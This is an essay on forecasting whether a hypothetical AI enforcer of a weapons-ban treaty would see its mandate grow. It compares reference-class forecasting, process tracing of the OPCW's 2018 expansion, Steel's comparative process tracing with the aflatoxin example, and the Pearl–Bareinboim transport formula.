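Hanson looked for a pattern in the long history of growth. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy eventually about every 15. He extrapolated these jumps in growth rate to a next era in which the economy would double every week or two. He also told readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, just as people had once said the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

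Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this sort of argument "reference class tennis". Another forum member had already grouped the expected transformation with religious and political beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. In both cases, a forecast that things would continue roughly as before would have been badly wrong. The three classes give incompatible forecasts, and each looks reasonable to the person who picked it.

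Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for some predictions. A student who always plans to finish homework ten days early, and always finishes one day early, will probably finish one day early next time. The new case is as similar to the past ones as they are to each other, and much the same forces operate in all of them. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He thought AI differed too much from farming or industry to be treated as another case of the same kind, and preferred to reason from causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions.

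Hanson replied that he had offered many arguments besides the extrapolation and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson also denied that outside and inside views are sharply separate. He said that outside views use fairly superficial features widely known to be useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference, so the main issue is how well grounded the concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had predicted using those concepts.

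This demand is fair, and a causal theory of mandate growth would have to meet it too. An outsider can easily check whether an enforcer has a budget, but not whether it wants a larger department. Experts' explanations of political events also have a poor record. Green and Armstrong cite a study in which 20 experts did no better than chance at forecasting foreign-policy conflicts. In the study that INFORMS describes, experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41% of the 35 they made with low confidence. These results are evidence against unaided judgement in particular, since the experts did not have to identify causes and check for them one by one.

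Hanson's own series is weak by the standards that make project forecasts work, because it contains very few transitions and its measure changes from brain size to population to economic output. Yudkowsky's condition is more useful for the AI enforcer, and the result depends on which kind of growth we want to predict. Agencies, courts, central banks and police forces differ in many ways, but they all have human staff. The enforcer has none, so it differs from them in a way that they don't differ from each other. Automated control systems have no staff either, but they rarely have to interpret a treaty. So none of the six classes is a close match for growth that the enforcer takes for itself.

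The record of what governments do with treaty bodies is better evidence about whether they would expand an AI enforcer's powers than about how the AI itself would behave. The states on the enforcer's council would be the same kind of governments that gave new powers to the chemical weapons inspectors, and some of the same pressures would act on them. The evidence is still imperfect, because governments may find an AI easier or harder to trust with extra work.

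These arguments are harder to settle because the terms "inside view" and "outside view" are ambiguous. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use them in several related senses, and that Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace them with clearer terms. A critic who says that "the outside view" predicts mission creep may have counted cases, or may have remembered a few that seemed similar. The project studies support counting cases much better than they support relying on remembered resemblances.

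### Rules for choosing a class

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar, then tested forecasts on 52 real projects. Forecasts became more accurate as they matched projects on more properties, but each added property left fewer projects in the class and made the results less reliable.

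Narrowing the class to cases that resemble the AI enforcer quickly leaves few or no cases. There have been many treaty bodies, but very few had coercive powers of their own, as the European Commission of the Danube did, and no AI system has run one. We could also start from automated systems and narrow the class to those that enforce rules against people, which would leave traffic cameras and similar devices. Both routes follow Reichenbach's advice but end in different classes, and the advice does not include a way to choose between them.

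Averaging several classes avoids having to choose one and offers some protection against a forecaster who picks the most convenient comparison. But in Green and Armstrong's experiment, the four methods that combined all the analogies were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for using each expert's closest analogy. An average also depends heavily on how one draws up the list of classes. Suppose the growth rates for the six classes in the table were 60%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 80% and 10%. The average is about 57%. If someone splits automated control systems into traffic cameras, railway signals and lift controls, each with a rate of 10%, the average over the eight classes falls to 45%, although no institution has behaved differently. Weighting the classes by similarity would help only if we knew which similarities matter.

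Forecasters with plenty of data can sometimes choose which past cases count without any theory of causes. They group the cases by different properties and keep the groupings that predict best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that this choice becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, but that purely statistical tools cannot settle it for an individual case. The weapons-ban enforcer is an individual case, and there are no earlier AI enforcers to test a grouping on.

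The remaining option is to define the class by shared causes. For example, it could contain all bodies whose equipment could do other jobs at little extra cost. This class would cut across the six in the table, since it could include a police force and London's traffic cameras but not a court. It would also be less arbitrary, because it would have a stated connection with the growth of mandates. But using it relies on the two premises of mechanism-based inference. Drawing up the class assumes that adaptable equipment helped mandates grow, and putting the enforcer in it requires showing that the enforcer's equipment would be adaptable too.

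The same is true of many everyday comparisons, though it is less obvious. A critic who groups the enforcer with police forces because both watch people assumes that surveillance helps explain why mandates grow. If surveillance doesn't affect this, the similarity is as irrelevant to predicting whether the enforcer's mandate would grow as the fact that both use electricity.

Counting cases is still useful when we choose the reference class by causes. A causal argument may show that the enforcer is at risk of expanding without showing how large the risk is, and the proportion of similar bodies that expanded would give a rough estimate. Counting would also help answer Hanson's question about track records, because we could check whether bodies with adaptable equipment expanded more often than bodies without it.

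## What counts as a cause of mandate growth

Police forces and traffic cameras belong in the same class only if adaptable equipment helps mandates grow. Explaining how it helps means describing a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a result under stated conditions. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave much the same definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, a paper on explanation in biology.

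Machamer and colleagues give the example of a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The cell releases molecules that drift across a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. If we write such a process as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow that nobody can explain leaves the account incomplete. They also point out that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, so naming the drug is only the start of an explanation. Likewise, "bureaucracy" doesn't explain why a mandate grew unless we also say what the bureaucrats did.

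They left open whether their account fits social life. In *Social Mechanisms*, Ylikoski reports a 1989 definition by the social theorist Jon Elster, in which a mechanism is an unbroken chain of links between a cause and its result. The links may be people's intentions as well as physical causes. Ylikoski also describes a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman that divides such a chain into three stages. First, a situation changes what people want, believe or can do. Then they act on this, and finally their actions combine into a social outcome.

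Coleman thought social scientists were weakest at explaining how actions combine. In one model of housing, residents who do not favour segregation still end up in segregated neighbourhoods. A mandate could grow in a similar way. If ten states each want one small addition to a treaty, and each supports the others' additions in return for its own, the enforcer will gain ten tasks even though no state wanted its mandate to be that broad.

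### Correlations, laws and plausible stories

Suppose older agencies have wider mandates. This correlation does not show what widens them. Someone might add that older agencies also have more staff, and that agencies with more staff have wider mandates. Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, agree with the political scientist James Mahoney that this only explains one correlation by another. We would still need to know what the extra staff do to widen the mandate.

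"All mandates grow" would be a law, and the Danube commission's eighty years on the river are enough to refute it. A claim about a mechanism can survive such a counterexample, because the conditions that trigger the mechanism may have been missing. Claims of this kind suit the social sciences, which have few well-established laws. Persson, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Social Contexts*, describes Elster's mechanisms as a substitute meant to fill the gap between laws and mere description. But the conditions have to be stated in advance, because otherwise anyone can rescue a bad theory by saying afterwards that they were missing.

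Plausible stories are harder to tell from mechanisms because they have the same form. Ylikoski distinguishes an account of how something could have happened from an account of how it did, and there are usually several ways an event could have happened. He also warns that social scientists often name a process after its result and believe they have explained it. "Mission creep" is a name of this kind, and "layering" arguably is too. Falleti and Lynch include layering in a table of mechanisms and define it as the slow change of an institution through successive amendments. That definition describes how a mandate might grow on paper but not why anyone wrote the amendments.

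In *Explaining social behavior* (2010), Elster complains that some scholars find variables that fit their data, look for a causal story to go with them, and then write as if the story had come first. He calls this "bogus science". It is easy to do with the history of institutions, because researchers can find an official who gained from almost any agency's expansion.

### Where the causes sit

Proposed causes of mandate growth lie in the motives of an institution's staff, the structure of the organisation, or its surroundings. The table lists seven, all of them hypotheses, and the last column gives the evidence that would support each one.

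| Location | Cause | Starting condition | Steps | What we would observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff motives | Ambition | Officials gain pay or rank by running larger departments | Officials propose extra tasks, and principals accept some | Proposals that begin inside the body, from people whose careers then benefit |
| Staff motives | Fear of closure | The original task is nearly complete, or the body's authority will soon lapse | Staff look for other work and offer to do it | A search for new tasks that intensifies as the end approaches |
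| Structure | Rewards for measured activity | The budget depends on a count, such as cases opened | Units stretch the definition of a case to raise the count | Growth mainly in the activities that count, which slows when the counting rule changes |
| Structure | Precedent | The mandate is vague, and earlier rulings guide later ones | The body rules that a borderline case is within its mandate, then applies the ruling to similar cases | A series of rulings that each rely on the last and reach a little further |
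| Surroundings | A capable body at hand | Principals face a new problem, and an existing body has suitable staff or equipment | Principals find an extra task cheaper than a new body | Requests that begin with the principals and mention what the body can already do |
| Surroundings | Crisis | A disaster makes inaction costly for politicians | Principals widen the body's powers quickly and later have little reason to repeal them | Sudden growth after disasters, with few reversals |
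| Surroundings | Organised beneficiaries | The existing task benefits a group that can lobby | The group presses the principals for more | Lobbying before each expansion, by those who gain from it |

The location matters because an AI enforcer would replace the staff and leave much of the rest in place. Ambition and fear of closure both require someone who wants a career or a job. If an AI system had no equivalent of these wants, the causal chain would fail at its first step, because nobody inside the body would propose the extra work. The history of human agencies cannot settle whether AI systems have anything equivalent.

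Replacing human officials with an AI enforcer would change the structural causes only in part. A legislature could still tie the enforcer's budget to the number of cases it opens. The AI might respond differently, because officials stretch the definition of a case for reasons that a machine may not have. But its developers may have trained it specifically to open more cases. A person or a machine would also still have to interpret a vague mandate.

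Replacing an agency's human staff with an AI would hardly change the agency's political environment. It would still answer to governments that face voters, lobbyists and new problems, though those governments might trust an AI more or less than a human agency.

The treaty on engineered pathogens illustrates this sorting. Its enforcer has a fixed yearly allowance, so the starting condition for rewards on measured activity is absent by design. The enforcer's authority lapses after twenty years, which would give a human staff good reason to fear closure. It can watch laboratories everywhere, so the condition for "a capable body at hand" holds from its first day.

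### Testing a cause in one case

A researcher can use process tracing to find out whether one of these causes contributed to a particular expansion. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, define it as the analysis of evidence about the sequence of events within a case, to develop or test hypotheses about the mechanism behind the case. They illustrate the idea with a row of fifty fallen dominoes. The first domino may have knocked down the rest, or someone may have bumped the table. The fact that all fifty fell may not show which happened, but the positions of the pieces, or a witness who heard them fall in succession, could.

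The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of test that differ in how much passing or failing them shows about a hypothesis, and explained them with a murder inquiry. A hoop test looks for something that must be there if the hypothesis is true, such as the suspect having been in the state on the day of the murder. A suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but one who was there is only a little more suspicious, since many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the hypothesis were false. A suspect caught holding the smoking gun is strongly implicated, but one without it isn't cleared, since they may have hidden it.

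The difference is easy to see in numbers. Suppose we begin by thinking that a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and then look for a piece of evidence. These figures are invented, and the last two columns follow from Bayes' rule:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance of it if false | Our confidence if we find it | Our confidence if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
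| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

The power that chemical weapons inspectors gained in 2018, to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, is a good test case. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had run a fact-finding mission in Syria since 2014, but the mission did not name culprits. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body to do so, which the UN and the OPCW ran jointly. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate, which ended in November 2017. In June 2018 Britain and its allies proposed giving the task to the OPCW's own staff, and a special session of its member states approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24.

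One hypothesis is that the staff took the power themselves. If so, they must have begun naming culprits on the OPCW's own authority before the vote. They had not. The earlier findings came from the joint body, which had the Security Council's permission. The hypothesis fails this hoop test, so we can discard it.

Another hypothesis is that governments had a task to assign and gave it to a capable body. This requires that the OPCW already had suitable investigators and that the proposal came from governments, and both are true. Failing these hoop tests would have ruled the hypothesis out, but passing them doesn't confirm it, because a subtler version of the ambition hypothesis also passes them. Officials who wanted the power could have privately encouraged Britain to propose it.

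The text of the decision is stronger evidence. In it, the states told the staff to work on attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or judged likely, so they were plainly building on work the OPCW already did. But they might have chosen the OPCW for another reason and only then made use of its existing mission. A memo from early 2018 in which a government rejected the idea of a new body because the OPCW already had investigators would be much stronger evidence that the existing mission influenced the choice.

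Another possibility is that governments that had lost in the Security Council went to the OPCW mainly because Russia could not block them there. No state has a veto at the OPCW, and a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough when consensus fails. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about an AI enforcer. If capability was decisive, an enforcer that can watch every laboratory will attract new tasks, whereas if the voting rule was decisive, much depends on how the treaty's council votes.

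Finding no clear evidence of staff ambition would mean little, because officials have good reason to lobby quietly. When evidence is still secret, Bennett and Checkel suggest predicting what it will contain. Checkel did this in a study of how small groups inside international organisations influence their members. He based his predictions on interviews and public documents, and meeting minutes released later confirmed them. A historian of the OPCW could write down now what its internal papers should contain if ambition drove the change, and check when they become public.

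Tracing one case well shows that a cause operated once, but not how common that cause is. Bennett and Checkel say that a researcher can rarely know beforehand whether an explanation drawn from one case will apply to others.

### The same mechanism in another setting

The vote at the OPCW also illustrates Falleti and Lynch's main argument that the same mechanism can have different results in different contexts. They borrow the example of gunpowder, which explodes when a spark reaches it unless the air is too damp. In 2017 and again in 2018, most of the governments voting wanted international investigators to name those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia's veto was enough to defeat them in the Security Council, but Russia had no veto at the OPCW and was outvoted.

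So listing the causes present in an AI enforcer is not enough to predict whether its mandate would grow. If the weapons-ban treaty could be amended only by consensus, states might want to give the enforcer a new task and agree that it was the best body for the job, but still fail to assign it. They might also look for a forum with easier rules, as they did in 2018.

Mahoney defines a mechanism as something that always produces its outcome when it operates. Falleti and Lynch reject this, and hold that nobody can predict the outcome from the type of mechanism alone. They acknowledge that this lets a researcher pick whichever features of the context fit a result that has already happened, so they propose using theory to specify beforehand which features matter. For the enforcer, that would mean naming features such as the council's voting rule and the existence of rival bodies before anyone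 knows whether the mandate has grown.

The context can also change while the institution stays the same. Falleti and Lynch describe policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because nobody adapts it to new circumstances. Lynch used policy drift to help explain why some welfare states came to favour the elderly over children and working-age adults, as populations aged and labour markets closed to younger people. Something similar could happen to a weapons ban. If machines that synthesise DNA became ordinary hospital equipment, the enforcer would enter hospitals to inspect them, using a power it already had. Patients might see no difference between this and mission creep, but it would not be mission creep in the sense used here, because no one would have added to the enforcer's mandate.

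The same mechanism can still operate in different places. Falleti and Lynch give the example of boundary control, in which people who dominate part of a larger system defend their part against outsiders. Researchers have found it among cultural regions resisting a central government, authoritarian provincial leaders in democratic countries, and senior professors in Italian universities. But these are all groups of people, and applying a mechanism to a machine takes a further argument. One method for making that argument is the philosopher Daniel Steel's comparative process tracing.

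### Starting from disputed causes

A critic can object that mechanism-based inference starts from premises nobody has established, because scholars disagree about why human bureaucracies grow. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to maximize their budgets. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy later replied that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office close to ministers and are happy to hand off routine work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, who directed the FBI for decades, resisted taking on drug enforcement. If experts cannot settle what ambitious officials want, a forecast of what growth would remain without their ambition may be worthless. Counting past cases seems safer because it doesn't require taking a side in the dispute.

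Extrapolating from past outcomes is safer only if whatever caused them will be about as strong in the new case, which is the question at issue for an AI enforcer.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 comparable bodies expanded their mandates. One theory is that staff ambition caused every expansion, and another is that principals caused them all by assigning new tasks. Suppose also that an AI enforcer would have no ambition. Its chance of expanding is then near zero under the first theory and about 60% under the second. Someone who finds the theories equally credible should estimate about 30% and admit that the true figure could be far from it. Extrapolating from the record gives 60%, the same figure as the second theory, so it isn't neutral between the two. Someone who believes the first theory could defend 60% only by arguing that the AI will be ambitious after all, or that some new cause will make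 up the difference.

This reply does not strengthen the disputed premises, and extrapolation still has the advantage of including causes that nobody has noticed. But the dispute weakens some lines of the table more than others. Ambition is hard to document because officials seldom write it down. Votes, proposals and treaty amendments leave public records, which is why we learned more from the OPCW case about the governments than about the staff. The causes in an institution's surroundings are therefore the easiest to check, and replacing the staff with an AI would change them least.

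## Carrying a causal claim from human institutions to AI

Suppose a historian showed that governments expanded the OPCW's powers in 2018 because it was capable and already available. That would explain one expansion of a human institution, but we would still have to show that governments would treat an AI enforcer the same way. Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation. It arises when we apply a causal claim about a system someone has studied to one that nobody can study directly, and the two probably differ in ways that affect the result.

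Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is mostly about biology and social policy. Toxicologists test a chemical on rats because testing it on people would be unethical, and a government tests a welfare programme on a small group before offering it to everyone. In the argument about mandates, human institutions are the studied system and the AI enforcer is the target.

### Simple induction and the extrapolator's circle

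The easiest approach is to assume that a causal claim carries over unless someone has a specific reason to think it doesn't. Steel calls this simple induction. It resembles outcome extrapolation, but carries over a claim about causes instead of a frequency. For the weapons ban, the argument would be that governments give new tasks to capable human institutions and nobody has shown that they would treat an AI differently, so they would give new tasks to the AI enforcer too.

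Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that simple induction is, oddly, easiest to justify where we know least, because when we know little about two systems, we also know of few differences between them. An AI enforcer that nobody has built is an extreme case. There is also no obvious reason to assume similarity by default rather than difference. And if someone finds a difference, simple induction gives us no way to decide whether it matters.

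Trying to solve this problem by checking that the same causes operate in both systems leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) illustrates it with a chain of causes, X → Z → Y. Suppose experimenters know that X causes Y in one population by way of Z. To confirm that the same chain exists in a second population, they would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But then they would already know that X causes Y in the second population, and the original experiment would add nothing. Similarly, someone who had watched governments give new tasks to several AI enforcers would not need the OPCW's history.

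### Rats, mice and a mould toxin

Steel proposes comparative process tracing as a way out of the circle. A researcher first traces the causal process in the studied system, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on crops such as groundnuts.

Aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats, but a standard strain of laboratory mouse developed no tumours even when its food contained 150,000 parts per billion (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025, *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*). People who had eaten contaminated food had more liver cancer, but the same populations had high rates of hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not experiment on people, so they needed to know whether humans are more like rats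 or more like mice. Rats and mice are equally close relatives of ours, so simple induction gives two opposite answers.

In outline, the process has four stages:

1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound.
2. Other enzymes attach some of this compound to glutathione, a molecule that neutralises it.
3. Some of what escapes binds to DNA and forms what chemists call adducts.
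4. The adducts cause mutations, which can lead to a tumour.

The first stage happens in all three species, but the important difference is at the second, which protects mice. In laboratory tests, mouse liver made the reactive compound nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver, so the first stage alone would suggest that mice are in the most danger. For the second stage, Eaton and colleagues cite one study in which mouse liver had about 50 times the neutralising activity of rat liver and another in which it had 10 times as much. Human liver had little or none. Rats are therefore the better guide to the danger for humans, because the two species are similar at this stage.

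Experiments that altered the second stage support this explanation. When researchers disabled the gene for the main neutralising enzyme in mice, they formed 112 times as many DNA adducts as ordinary mice. Rats became resistant to liver tumours when researchers gave them substances that switched on a closely related gene. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison between species, because species differ in many other ways.

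The comparison was less successful at showing how dangerous aflatoxin is to people. Trott reports that human cells had more adducts than rat cells did, which suggested that the effect in rats might be a minimum for humans. But Trott also notes that the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living animals, and that rat cells in a dish would be a fairer comparison. *Aflatoxin B1*, a review of research on the toxin, reports that studies of liver cells from all three species found the most adducts in the rat cells. It therefore seems doubtful that the effect in rats is a minimum for humans, although this doesn't weaken the case for preferring rats to mice.

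Researchers avoided the circle because they never had to follow a person from the first contaminated meal to a tumour. Steel also recommends comparing the two systems late in the process, at a bottleneck through which every effect of the cause must pass. If a change in the cause changes what happens at the bottleneck, differences at earlier stages did not block it, so researchers don't need to check them one by one.

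Steel supports the method with the extrapolation theorem, which Russo (2009) sets out in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book. Suppose a cause raises the chance of a result in the studied population, and no route from the cause to the result lowers that chance. If at least some members of the target population have the same mechanism with nothing disrupting it, the cause raises the chance of the result there too. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but not its size.

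### Following a new task to the enforcer

We can apply the method to one cause of mandate growth, principals handing over new tasks. The stages in the table below come from human cases such as the OPCW. We inferred the entries about AI from the design of the weapons-ban treaty, since nobody has studied governments giving new tasks to an AI enforcer.

| Stage | How an AI enforcer might differ from a human body | What we could observe before deployment |
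|---|---|---|
| 1. The states face a new problem | Probably little, since the problem comes from outside | Problems that the states already want solved |
| 2. The enforcer has equipment that suits the problem | Software may be easier to adapt than a trained staff | Trials of the system on tasks outside its mandate |
| 3. The states prefer the enforcer to a new body | They may find it cheaper, or trust it less | Officials' stated views, and their decisions about existing AI systems |
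| 4. The council approves the task | Probably little, since governments still cast the votes | The voting rule, but not the votes |
| 5. The enforcer carries out the task | It may be incapable of the task, or its training may lead it to refuse | Tests in simulated settings |

An AI enforcer is most likely to differ from a human one at the second, third and fifth stages, so those are the ones to study first. Engineers could study the second before any treaty came into force by taking a system built to detect orders for dangerous DNA and measuring how much extra work it needs to detect orders for chemical weapons ingredients. If a week of retraining were enough, the enforcer would be easier to adapt than an inspectorate that has to recruit chemists.

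The third stage is harder to study, and governments could be either more or less willing to expand an AI's role than a human institution's. They might give an AI extra work because it costs them almost nothing, or withhold work because they fear what it could do with more power. Their decisions about other AI systems are some guide, but letting a benefits-checking program also look for tax fraud is much less risky than widening the remit of an armed inspector.

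The council's vote is a bottleneck because, under this treaty, the enforcer can receive an authorised task only through that vote. In the aflatoxin case, researchers could examine the critical stage in human tissue. Here we can read the voting rule in advance, but we cannot observe how the states would vote in a real crisis. If the council approved a task and the enforcer then failed at the fifth stage, its formal mandate would have grown without any mission creep.

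Because the first and fourth stages depend on governments and not on the enforcer's staff, there is good reason to think that governments *could* expand an AI enforcer's mandate much as they expand a human institution's. How often they would do so depends largely on the third stage.

Steel's theorem cannot settle even the direction of the effect, because it requires that no causal route oppose the others, and capable equipment may also work against growth. The abilities that make the enforcer convenient could alarm some of the states, which might then tighten its mandate or insist on a separate body for each new task.

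It would also help to know whether the process is the same across human institutions before carrying it over to an AI. *Going beyond the single case* (2022), a political science preprint, proposes comparing two or more traced cases to see whether the conditions and each part of the process were similar. If the International Atomic Energy Agency gained its tasks in much the same way as the OPCW did, we would have less reason to worry that the OPCW's history was peculiar to the war in Syria.

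### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a mathematical way to carry causal effects between populations that differ. The simplest version of their transport formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

For mission creep, the symbols could have these meanings:

- P is a probability among human institutions, and P\* is a probability among AI enforcers.
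- x is the creation of a body with a single task.
- do(x) means that someone brings x about. This is different from finding bodies that already have a single task, since those may be unusual in other ways.
- y is the result we want to predict, that within twenty years the body does more than its original mandate allowed.
- z is a circumstance that affects how likely the result is. Here it has two values: either the principals can add tasks easily or they cannot.
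- The vertical bar means "given", and Σ_z means that we work out the product for each value of z and add the results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of growth is 0.8 where principals can easily add tasks and 0.2 where they cannot. If 90% of human institutions are in the first group and 10% are in the second, the overall probability of growth among human institutions is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

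Outcome extrapolation would apply this 74% to AI enforcers too. But states might be so wary of AI enforcers that most treaties creating them require consensus for any new task. If only 10% of AI enforcers had principals who could add tasks easily, the formula would give 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Both calculations use the same effect of easy amendment and differ only in how common easy amendment is. For a single enforcer, we can read the 10% as the chance that its council will find it easy to add tasks. This chance may be above zero even under a consensus rule, because states can trade favours.

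### Why the disputed figure comes from humans

The first probability inside the sum, P(y | do(x), z), has no asterisk because its values, 0.8 and 0.2, come from human institutions. The formula works only if these values also hold for AI enforcers in the same circumstances. In other words, once we know whether the principals can add tasks easily, it must make no further difference whether the enforcer is a human agency or an AI.

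People who agree on the arithmetic and on the treaty's voting rule could still disagree about this, for instance over how much staff ambition contributes to growth. Someone might also think that an AI enforcer would stretch unclear rules even where the council could not agree on a new task. If they therefore raised the second figure from 0.2 to 0.5, the answer would rise from 26% to 53%.

The first figure affects the answer less than the second because it applies to only 10% of the enforcers. If distrust of AI halved it from 0.8 to 0.4, the answer would fall only from 26% to 22%. A forecaster who expects most AI enforcers to have rigid treaties should therefore concentrate on what would happen under them.

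Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, and reweighting of this kind deals only with the first. First, the populations can have different amounts of a relevant factor, such as the proportion of bodies with easily amended mandates. Second, the factor can have a stronger influence in one population than in the other. Third, the chain of causes itself can differ, with a link missing or added.

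Khosrowi gives an example from education in which extra teaching makes ordinary schooling more effective. The effect of schooling is b + gW, where b is its effect without extra teaching, W is the amount of extra teaching and g is how much each unit of it adds. If b is 1, g is 2 and W is 1, schooling has an effect of 3. A second population has half as much extra teaching, so simple reweighting predicts an effect of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. But pupils there might look down on anyone who needs extra help, and the stigma might lower those children's confidence and marks. If g is −2 in that population, the effect of schooling is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Measuring the amount of extra teaching more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

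The obvious way to check the disputed figure is to measure how often AI enforcers outgrow their mandates under each kind of treaty. But anyone with those measurements could predict how AI enforcers would behave without using human institutions, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, says that Pearl and Bareinboim's method, like some others, clarifies the conditions under which an extrapolation would be valid but does not explain how to find evidence that those conditions hold.

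### Predicting an effect that nobody has seen

Comparative process tracing may not be able to provide that evidence. Khosrowi argues in the 2019 paper that Steel's main example of the method was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, and the task was to decide whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor its effect has happened yet in the target population, so there is much less to compare.

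Free bed nets treated with insecticide reduce malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Suppose a programme worked in one country and a second country is considering it. Nobody in the second country has received a net yet, so its statistics, however many households they cover, cannot show how people there would use the nets. A forecast about an AI enforcer has the same problem, because no council has ever had the chance to give one a new task.

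Khosrowi suggests two partial solutions. One is to test parts of the process separately. Researchers could catch mosquitoes in the second country and see whether the insecticide kills them, without giving anyone a net. For the enforcer, they could similarly test in a laboratory how easily the system adapts to new work, or whether it accepts a task outside its original instructions.

The other solution is to ask the people involved. Villagers may know that they would use the nets for fishing, and diplomats may know which problems their governments would hand to an enforcer that could already search every laboratory. But people can misjudge what they would do, and they may have reasons to lie. A government that hoped to use the enforcer against its rivals would hardly admit this while it was still asking them to sign. As one precaution, Khosrowi mentions asking people about others' behaviour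 instead of their own. Here, that would mean asking each delegation what it expected the others to propose.

These methods could show that a stage is missing or very different, but they would not give a precise probability of growth. A small trial of the whole arrangement would provide more direct evidence, though it would partly replace the extrapolation instead of supporting it. This would hardly matter to a state deciding whether to join, since it wants a good forecast whatever its source. The more serious problem with a trial is that an enforcer with weak powers over three laboratories might attract few new tasks because it could do so little.

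### Extrapolating without tracing the process

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, praised Steel's method as the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggested in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* that some extrapolations may not need process tracing. He also argued that the method is similar in spirit to older accounts of reasoning by analogy. According to Russo, Steel conceded that the method is a form of analogical reasoning.

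Another way to make an extrapolation safer is to make the target resemble the case already studied. Both philosophers discuss an auction that shows this. In 1993 and 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to sell broadcasting licences and wanted to prevent monopolies and help small businesses. Researchers tested several auction designs in laboratory experiments, and the design chosen for the real sale in 1994 worked as expected. The organisers could set up the real auction to resemble the one in the laboratory.

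The founders of an AI enforcer could similarly copy the voting rules, funding and territorial limits of a body whose mandate had stayed narrow, such as the European Commission of the Danube. This would make the enforcer more like a known case in those respects, but it would not make an AI behave like the commission's engineers and river police.

Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, also deny that researchers always need evidence of mechanisms. Doctors know that patients from different ethnic groups may respond differently to drugs for high blood pressure. Either knowledge of mechanisms or ordinary clinical experience can suggest testing those groups separately, and in both cases doctors judge whether the drug works by the trial's results. Pérez-González and Iranzo trust evidence of mechanisms more when it counts against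 an extrapolation than when it supports one. The aflatoxin case fits this distinction. The discovery of a powerful defence in mice was a strong reason not to extend their results to humans. Rats and humans both lack that defence, but this was weaker support for extending the rat results, because the two species could still differ at some stage that nobody had examined.

This is a good reason to be cautious about any claim that an AI enforcer's mandate *will* grow because some of the familiar causes are present. But Pérez-González and Iranzo's alternative is statistical evidence about how people respond to a treatment, and we cannot run a comparable trial on institutions that do not exist. Without some account of the causal process, we would have only simple induction or a base rate from a disputed reference class.

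### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a cause seldom produces its effect without supporting factors, so a policy that worked in one place can fail in another where one of them is missing. One of her examples is class size. After smaller classes raised test scores in a Tennessee experiment, California reduced class sizes across the state in 1996. Its schools suddenly needed many more classrooms and thousands of extra teachers, and many of the people they hired were not fully qualified. The benefits were much harder to detect than in Tennessee.

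Khosrowi's 2021 paper describes Cartwright's remedy, which is to write out an extrapolation as an argument and list every premise that it needs. For the weapons ban, such an argument might run:

1. In some human institutions, having a capable body at hand led principals to give it new tasks.
2. It did so with the help of supporting factors, including money for the extra work, a legal way to assign it and enough political agreement.
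3. The AI enforcer would be a capable body with the same supporting factors.
4. So at least some councils would give an AI enforcer a new task that they would not otherwise have assigned to it.

The third premise is weak in this case. A large new task might need more computing than the enforcer's fixed allowance provides, and if the council can't raise the allowance, one supporting factor is missing. If the task needs hardly any extra computing, the limit will make little difference. Writing the argument out this way replaces a vague worry about whether AI is "different" with specific questions about the enforcer's computing allowance and the council's voting rule.

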